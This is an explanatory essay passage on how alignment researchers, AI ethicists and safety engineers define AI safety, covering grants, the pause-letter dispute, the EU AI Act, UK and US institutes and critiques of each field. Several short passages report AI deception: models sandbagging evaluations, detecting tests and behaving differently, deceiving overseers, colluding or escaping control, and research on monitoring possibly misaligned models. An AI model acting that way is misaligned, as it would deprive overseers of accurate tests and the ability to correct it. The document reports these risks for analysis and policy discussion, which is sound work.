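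NSF also included the alignment community's concerns, in less familiar words. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is what the bleach-using robot does, among the behaviours to prevent. It also said that safety might require researchers to inspect a model's internal logic, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. It did not mention superintelligence or extinction. It suggested settings such as health care and criminal justice, but did not list fairness as a notion of safety, and it excluded research on defending systems against attackers.

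In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. By a rough sorting of their summaries, eight are about robots, vehicles, power networks or controllers that learn by trial and error. A Princeton team is building a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in when its actions become unsafe, much like the conventional devices that TR 5469 encourages. A ninth is about recognising data unlike anything in a model's training.

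The other two grants are for work on generative AI. Harvard researchers proposed checks to stop systems like ChatGPT straying from their intended behaviour, in the near and the long term. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois promised assurance for "mission-critical" situations, less bias and discrimination, and alignment with human values. The team's summary covers all three meanings of safety, but it was written to please a funder and is weak evidence of what the researchers will do.

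Open Philanthropy had also helped to pay for the 2015 grants. The wording of that call, "robust and beneficial", led to projects that included economics, weapons policy and the theory of superintelligence, while the 2023 call led mostly to control engineering and machine learning. The calls differed in more than wording. In 2023, NSF made the awards itself and Open Philanthropy could only observe the reviews. NSF's applicants came from American universities and research non-profits, where many control engineers already knew how to write an NSF proposal. Without a list of the rejected proposals, nobody can say how much the wording put other people off. But a proposal on the theory of superintelligence would have had trouble meeting the requirement to list the conditions under which a system is safe, because the system does not exist yet.

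The programme also shows how a subject can move from one community to another. One of the 2015 grants went to Thomas Dietterich, who wanted AI systems to behave cautiously when they met what he called "unknown unknowns", things their designers had not anticipated. In 2023 NSF used the same phrase for what systems in its programme had to withstand. Safety engineers face the same problem in the unknown hazardous situations covered by ISO 21448.

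### The pause letter

Some ethicists argue that concern about existential risk takes money and attention away from people AI is already harming. This argument became prominent in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and also of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. It asked for regulators, audits, liability for harm, watermarks to identify AI-made material, and public funding for technical AI safety research. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

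The first work cited in its footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argued that ever-larger language models had environmental costs, absorbed prejudice from their training data, and strung words together without understanding them. Google had pushed out Gebru, and later Mitchell, after a dispute that began with the paper.

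Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the AI pause letter on 31 March. They agreed with several recommendations, including watermarks, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harm is already happening and results from the acts of people and corporations. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

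Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* notes that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk had registered his own AI company that month, although a real pause would have restricted that company too.

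The two sides wanted many of the same rules but disagreed about who or what was to blame. The letter described systems that even their makers could not reliably control. The critics thought this language made the makers sound less responsible for what they had chosen to sell.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR answered in Scientific American that the real threats were harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. In June a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. That October Joy Buolamwini wrote that giving priority to hypothetical harms shifts resources and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones.

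*Big bang, low bar* answers *Nature* with a principle from risk management, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it does not answer Buolamwini, because discussing a risk that deserves attention can still draw attention away from something else.

Others reply that concern can grow, so a person who reads about runaway AI may become more worried about AI in general, including biased software. Both sides were predicting what people would do, and for most of 2023 they offered little evidence.

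The charge of distraction had also come from the other side. In 2015 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the danger with the *Terminator* scenario "isn't that it will happen, but that it distracts ...", by which he meant the issues that future AI would raise.

### Does it take attention?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the claim about attention. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

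The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the responses. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

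The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 points, whereas they should have fallen if existential risk distracted people from those harms. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

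One result supported the critics, but it narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In a single test, a difference that large would rarely occur by chance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and on average three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if no headline had any effect.

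The third experiment was a better test than the earlier ones because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, rather than one of each type. The rating rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on the public, but participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a newspaper editor has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings. Participants also answered after reading five headlines once, while the critics were worried about years of coverage. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

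Other research suggests that extinction draws less public attention than other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve the public in AI governance, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting activism. They found that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Politicians' attention is harder to measure, and two events from late 2023 suggest different priorities. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as extreme risks. At the British summit at Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects connected with catastrophe. The organisers said they had concentrated on the most advanced AI because other international and national bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. That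 explanation is reasonable, but present harms still received less of the powerful participants' time over the two days.

### Does it take money?

The claim about funding is better tested by checking whether funders of work on present harms gave less after existential risk became prominent in 2023, because a survey of the public cannot settle it.

The grants for which figures are available do not show this. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, and the Humanity AI pledge followed two years later. Foundations can take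 many months to approve a grant, so the August decisions may date from before the pause letter, but that can't explain the later pledges. Publicity about existential risk may even have encouraged those pledges, although the arrival of ChatGPT is an equally plausible cause.

It is unclear whether NSF replaced fairness funding with safety funding. It made the third year's fairness grants with Amazon in 2022, and in February 2023 it opened a safety programme with a similar annual budget. But the fairness programme was planned to last three years, and Amazon's money was never available for anything else. NSF also published the safety call about three weeks before the date on the pause letter. NSF could have renewed the fairness programme, and nothing it has published explains why it did not.

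Twitter and Microsoft also cut their ethics teams before the letter appeared, during much larger layoffs. The clearest recent threat to fairness research in the United States has been political. In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion among the subjects affected.

Alignment's richest donors have mostly brought new money to the subject. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn were not major supporters of fairness research before they funded alignment. The critics could still argue that the money attracts students and staff who might otherwise have worked on present harms. Safety's growing share of conference papers is consistent with that, but the share would also grow if those people had come from other parts of machine learning.

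Competition is easiest to see inside a foundation that supports both causes. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation is a founding member of Humanity AI and also pays for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries to work on reducing AI risks. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists a grant of $300,000 in 2025 under "Special Initiatives" and one of $150,000 in 2026 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A group working on discrimination could plausibly have applied for the second grant. That grant is less than a third of what Humanity AI gave DAIR that year.

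## Which meaning governments wrote down

Companies and courts need to know which AI systems a law covers and which harms count. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers all three kinds of AI safety, in separate parts with different duties and starting dates. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* narrowed one of the Act's main definitions and postponed many of the duties.

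| Part of the Act | Harms it counts | Main evidence | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products | Injury, damage to property | Risk management records, tests and technical documents, often with an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 (originally 2027) |
| Listed high-risk uses | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | The same documents and, for some users, a fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
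| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Tests of the model, including simulated attacks, and incident reports | 2 August 2025 |

The duties closest to alignment research therefore began three years before those closest to safety engineering, a much older discipline. The EU's reason for the delay is that technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

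### Components that can injure people

Article 3 of the Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, defines a safety component as a part that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The European Commission's *Article 6* classifies an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU's listed product laws, and if that law requires a third-party assessment.

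The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives examples. A camera system that stops a factory robot when someone walks into its cell has a safety function. A program that times a lift's doors may serve only to keep the lift moving, but it also counts because a malfunction could injure a passenger. A program that recommends music in a toy does not count.

The 2026 amendment specifies that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The company that supplies the system determines that purpose, but its room to avoid the definition is limited, because the Act also takes the purpose from advertisements and sales material. The second half of the definition has not changed, so the lift doors still count. A driver who trusts an assistance system too much is a harder case. Salay and colleagues found that ISO 26262's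 definition of hazard leaves out this kind of overtrust. If the maker sells the system as a convenience and it works as designed, neither half of the Act's definition clearly covers it.

The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A safety engineer would recognise most of these requirements, although the Act sets no maximum failure rates and leaves the detail to technical standards.

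Many engineers will encounter these requirements only through other laws. The Act already left cars and aircraft mostly to their own laws, and the 2026 amendment did the same for machinery. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Lifts, toys and medical devices stay under the Act.

### Decisions about people

The second route to "high-risk" is a list of uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. These are the ethics community's usual subjects. The list covers the wrongly low credit limit that Guide 51 leaves out. An algorithm like the American hospital one would probably count too, under essential public services, if a European public health service used it to decide who gets extra care.

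A maker can exempt a listed system from the label by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The maker must record its reasons and register the system, and the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

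Makers have the same duties for these uses as for safety components. A credit-scoring company therefore has to run a risk-management process that comes from product safety, and a lift company has to examine its training data for bias. Such bias could matter to passengers if the door-control program is worse at detecting people in wheelchairs. For listed uses, makers mostly check their own compliance, and only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor.

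Some of the organisations that use these systems also have a duty of their own. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe:

- how, how often and for how long they will use it;
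- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what could go wrong for them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what they will do if something does go wrong, including how they will handle complaints.

They then send the results to a regulator on a standard questionnaire. These are the ethics community's questions, but the article does not require the organisation to measure error rates by group or to consult the people affected. A hospital could complete the form without discovering what Obermeyer's team found. For that information, it would depend on the maker's instructions, which under another article must describe the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", much as a model card does.

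Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to which group, but European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The original Act let makers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to makers and users of other AI. They may use the data only if no other data would work, and they must protect it and delete it afterwards. The amendment does not require this wider group to look for bias.

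The amendment also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under Article 113 of the EU AI Act (*Entry into force and application*), the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Union's possible safeguards for dignity and privacy include "refusal training", a standard technique in alignment work.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act's third part applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of the damage they could do to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

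The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, which is the alignment community's view of where danger comes from. IEC 61508 starts instead from a stated use. The recital also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with major accidents, bias and discrimination.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires companies to test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Companies must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

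The code concentrates on fewer harms than the law. It specifies four risks that companies must examine:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
3. Large-scale cyberattacks
4. Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Discrimination is one of many other risks that companies have to consider. It also appears in a list of ten tendencies that could cause a systemic risk. The list includes "misalignment with human intent", "discriminatory bias" and "lack of performance reliability", so each community would find its own typical fault there. But the code treats all three as possible causes of a larger harm, and a model's bad treatment of one small group might not count as a systemic risk.

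Most of the evidence comes from tests on the model. Testers have to bring out everything it can do and guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and its measures against them. The report resembles an assurance case because the company has to judge whether the risks are acceptable, but the company also sets the criteria for that judgment. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

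The Act covers the different harms in its definition of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under such a rule, the hospital algorithm's manufacturer would have had to report unlawful discrimination once somebody found it, even if the software had predicted costs correctly.

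### From "safety" to "security"

According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, participants at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 considered misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing, and also discussed disinformation and inequality. At about the same time, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, but it had no power to regulate them.

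The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four subjects for the institute's early tests: abilities that criminals and other attackers could misuse, effects on society (including biased outputs and "systemic discrimination"), the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control. The institute might also develop ways to check training data for bias, and it planned to draw on experience from safety-critical infrastructure. The plan included the concerns of all three communities, though those of ethicists and engineers had a smaller part.

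On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

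That fairly describes the institute's first published test results, from May 2024, which covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous action and safeguards. It does not fit the 2023 plan, which included bias under one of its four subjects.

Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but did not specify where the fairness programme would go.

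In engineering, *security* means protection against people who attack a system on purpose, while safety engineers mostly deal with accidents. The two need different evidence. If a controller gives a dangerous output for one input in ten million and handles 1,000 random inputs a day, the dangerous output will occur about once in 27 years. But an attacker who finds the bad input can send it every day, so a low failure rate in normal use is weak evidence that the controller is secure.

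The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists safety measures and security measures as separate commitments in the EU's code. The security measures guard against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. "Security" in the British name refers more to national security, which means protecting the country from people who use AI to develop weapons, break into computers or commit fraud.

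Bias fits neither sense well, because it can harm people without an attacker. Loss of control doesn't need a human attacker either, but Kyle kept it in the remit and warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves". A model that deceives the people overseeing it behaves somewhat like an intruder, so security specialists can use familiar methods against it. Those methods are much less useful against a hospital program that gives sick people low scores.

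The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) also criticises the change, which it interprets as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence. It argues that the models' vulnerability to cyberattack makes such uses a threat to national security. By late 2026 the AI Security Institute described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, a description that uses neither "safety" nor "security".

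The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners, and had told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

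That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre would still test models, as alignment researchers do, but the announcement did not list discrimination or loss of control among the risks, whereas Britain had dropped only discrimination.

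### Two international lists of harms

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired the review, which became the International AI Safety Report. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Neither document is binding. The table compares the recommendation with the report's 2026 edition.

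| | UNESCO's recommendation | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AI of all kinds | The most capable general-purpose AI |
| Place of safety | One of ten principles, together with security | The subject of the whole report |
| Discrimination | A principle of its own, and a chapter on gender | No section of its own |
| Environment | A principle and a chapter | No section of its own |
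| Loss of control | A duty on people to keep oversight and responsibility | A section on whether systems could escape control |
| Main method | Assessing a system's ethical impact, with public participation | Reviewing research, including tests of models and their safeguards |

UNESCO's recommendation describes safety risks as "unwanted harms" and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack". Discrimination is an unwanted harm, so it could count as a safety risk. But the recommendation lists fairness, privacy and accountability as separate principles, as people in the ethics community usually did at the time.

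The International AI Safety Report has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2025 edition, which Roel Dobbe criticised from the standpoint of system safety, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced AI and has no separate section on any of these. It covers misuse (for crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons), unreliable behaviour, loss of control, and effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Unreliability concerns engineers, and jobs interest many ethicists, but most of the list matches the interests of an alignment laboratory.

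Human control also means different things in the two documents. UNESCO tells people not to hand over life-and-death decisions to AI and holds them responsible for what the AI does. This assumes people can take control back when they want to. Bengio and colleagues ask whether a future system might prevent them from doing so.

### Three American bills and a British proposal

In December 2026, the main proposals before the US Congress were also about the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

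The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model, as aircraft makers must before their planes carry passengers. This resembles the engineers' approach, although a regulator would need to decide what evidence is enough for a product not built for one stated use. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

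The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, draws more on alignment researchers' ideas. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. This liability is one answer to Nissenbaum's problem of "many hands", since a company could not excuse itself by saying that no employee meant to cause the harm. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

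All three proposals concern frontier AI, so they would probably not cover an ordinary program that scores patients or borrowers, however unfair its scores were.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

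Burnham's main worry is the same as the alignment community's, but two of the remedies, incident reporting and outside audits, are older. Airlines have reported incidents for decades, and the ethics community has long asked for audits. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Until negotiators define "beneficial use", it could mean anything from fair decisions about welfare payments to faster economic growth.

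## What each community misses

Critics of each community say its idea of safety leaves out something important. Most of these critics have a point, though the people they criticise usually have a reasonable reply.

### Alignment: intentions and boundaries

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that alignment researchers confuse a system that does what its makers intended with a safe one. In her terms, a statement of what people want from a system is a *requirement*. Safety work starts afterwards, when engineers ask whom the system could hurt while meeting it.

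Her example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. A car that always did so would do exactly what its designers intended, but it could still cut in front of a cyclist. So engineers add a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared. Making the car follow the lane instruction more faithfully would not produce this requirement.

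Khlaaf's objection fits Christiano's definition of alignment, which requires only that an AI try to do what its operator wants. It seems to fit MIRI's 2014 definition less well, because that one required "beneficial goals". But Khlaaf replies that complex systems with good goals also fail in ways their designers did not consider, so someone still has to look for hazards. She would not count alignment as part of safety.

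Roel Dobbe argues that researchers define the system too narrowly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) examines the first full International AI Safety Report, whose glossary defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters. That definition leaves out the people who use the system, the rules they work under and the training they receive. Dobbe's definition would include the doctors who reviewed borderline patients in the American hospital, but the glossary's would not. An analyst who used the glossary would therefore have had no reason to check whether the doctors' review worked.

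Dobbe also thinks the report treats a reliable model as a safe one. Increasingly accurate face recognition can reliably help someone persecute a minority, while airlines safely use weather forecasts that are often wrong, because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to deal with surprises. He concludes that a model cannot be safe on its own, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many critical uses he would choose a simpler model, or no model.

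He acknowledges that the report recommended system safety, though not in its executive summary. Some alignment researchers have also widened the boundary of what they study since then. Researchers working on *AI control* assume that a model may be misaligned and test whether monitoring and restrictions would still prevent damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a software library for such experiments in October 2025, according to AISI's index of its work. This approach resembles the engineers' old arrangement, in which a conventional device supervises the AI, although most of the experiments take place inside an AI company's own computer systems and leave out the customers.

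Raji and Dobbe had made a related argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, and the Uber crash in Tempe illustrates it well. Distributional shift, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, may explain why the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, but none of the five describes a company that disables a car's emergency brakes and relies on an inattentive operator.

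In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, Lazar and Nelson ask who decides which harms count. That question also applies to the EU's code of practice, which lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

The best reply from alignment researchers is that advanced AI breaks two assumptions the older methods rely on. These methods assume that analysts know what people will use the system for, and that a component behaves the same way in a test as it does afterwards. Unlike a pressure valve, a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently.

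Engineers have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases during ordinary driving, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval rules. Testing a dangerous language model in real use, however, exposes the public to it. Volkswagen's engineers had also written the deception into the code, where investigators could eventually read it. Developers don't write such a rule into a language model, and there is not yet a reliable way to find one that the model has learned.

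### Ethics: future capabilities and usable advice

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN in May 2023 that the concerns Timnit Gebru had raised at Google were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. This was a judgement about priorities and does not show that ethics researchers have overlooked anything. They could reply that the harms they study were already happening.

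Risks such as AI systems that collude or improve themselves appear almost only in the safety literature. One reason is that an audit compares decisions a system has already made, so it reveals little about a system that does not exist or an ability that nobody has used. Another is the view that language models string words together without understanding, as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described them in 2021. That was a useful warning about trusting their output, but it gave readers little reason to prepare for a model that could work for days towards a goal and deceive people along the way.

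Ethics researchers can reasonably answer that they do not need forecasts to limit dangerous uses. A rule that forbids police face searches applies to next year's software too. Gebru and Torres's demand that AI systems have a defined purpose would also exclude many of the systems that alignment researchers worry about, if companies accepted it. But companies have built general-purpose models anyway, and the demand gives little guidance on how to test them.

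The second criticism of the ethics community is that engineers cannot use much of its advice. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that ethical principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, owe duties to their patients, have long experience of putting principles into practice, and can lose their licences. AI developers had little of this. An experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) supports his argument. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. The participants who were first given the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and told to consider it did not answer noticeably differently from the others.

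Audits have done better than ethics codes. Microsoft removed gender prediction from its face-analysis service in 2022, four years after the *Gender Shades* audit. The audit was one of several pressures on the company, so nobody can say how much it contributed to the decision.

Facebook's advertising system is a clearer case of a fairness audit leading to a specification that an engineer could work to. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and asked for the same audience for all of them. The company's software, which chose who saw each one, showed the advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female. In 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing advertisements. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing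 advertisement with those eligible to see it and corrects the difference. By the end of 2023 it had to keep the difference by sex within 10% for 91.7% of the advertisements covered, and the difference by estimated race within 10% for 81%. An outside reviewer checked the results.

Laws that require audits have had mixed results. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits on only 18. Many of the others may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, but outsiders could not tell.

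In 2024 the US health department told hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to look for decision tools that use race, sex or similar factors as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The hospital algorithm did not use race, so this rule could have missed it.

### Engineering: averages and general-purpose models

An overall failure rate can hide who gets hurt. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses one adult in 1,000 and one child in 100, and children are 5% of the pedestrians it meets. It misses about 1.5 pedestrians in 1,000 overall, so it would pass a specification that allows two, even though it is ten times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

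Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature worked equally well across age, gender and skin tone. They labelled the people in 8,311 street photographs by these traits and checked whom the detectors missed. The first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that detection accuracy was 19.67% higher for adults than for children and 7.52% higher for people with lighter skin than for those with darker skin. The difference between men and women was about 1%.

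The age result is firmer than the skin-tone result. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the later journal version, reports a 20.14% gap for children and a gender gap at night in its abstract, but no longer lists the skin-tone gap among the main findings. The researchers had 20,115 labels for age but only 3,513 for skin tone, because skin colour is hard to judge from a small figure in a street scene. An earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, did find that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference.

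Both studies used research software. Carmakers do not publish such figures for their own detectors, which may also use radar or other sensors. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, reported tests of three cars on sale to the public. The cars drove in the dark towards a dummy crossing the road in various kinds of clothing. A Honda hit it in 84% of the runs and a Mazda in 88%, while a Subaru hit it once. The Honda and the Mazda had particular trouble when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes. A carmaker could have met a target for pedestrians in general and still have endangered road workers, whose employers require them to wear such strips.

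Engineers can reasonably reply that their methods do not require them to average over everybody. Since 2001, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an individual yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 as the most that workers should bear, and one in 10,000 as the most for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars, has long tested automatic braking with a child-sized dummy that runs out from behind parked cars. Engineers separate groups when they expect a difference. They expected one for children because children are small and run into roads, but it took researchers interested in discrimination to look for one by skin tone.

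Khlaaf shows that the usual engineering form can record such harm. In her sample entry, the hazard is a language model whose biased text disproportionately harms some groups. She rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Her definition of safety also covers money and other assets, so she could record the wrongly low credit limit that Guide 51 leaves out.

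At York, Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and Marten Kaas (2023) have gone further and designed an *ethics assurance case*. Its top claim is that using a system for a stated purpose, in a stated context, is ethically acceptable. To support it, developers must argue that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed among everyone affected. In the detector example, they would have to list children separately and explain why the higher risk to them was fair. The argument pattern can't establish whether their explanation is right, and it depends on developers thinking of the right groups.

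General-purpose models are a harder problem for engineers. Khlaaf writes that nobody can properly assess the risk of a model with no defined conditions of use, because it has too many possible applications. She proposes borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the *operational design domain*, which describes the conditions in which a system should work, such as dry motorways in daylight. Developers and auditors could then ask what happens when the system leaves those conditions.

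This works for a company that builds a product on top of a model, such as an assistant for hospital pharmacists. It works less well for the company that makes the model, since customers will use it in ways that no document covers. Dobbe would call this a reason to build something else. Alignment researchers would reply that such models are already in use, and that their makers still need evidence about how the models behave on tasks nobody has listed. Newer standards have filled only part of the gap. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), for instance, gives methods for treating unwanted bias in models that classify things or predict numbers. The hospital algorithm fits that description much better than a chatbot does.

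### The July 2026 test

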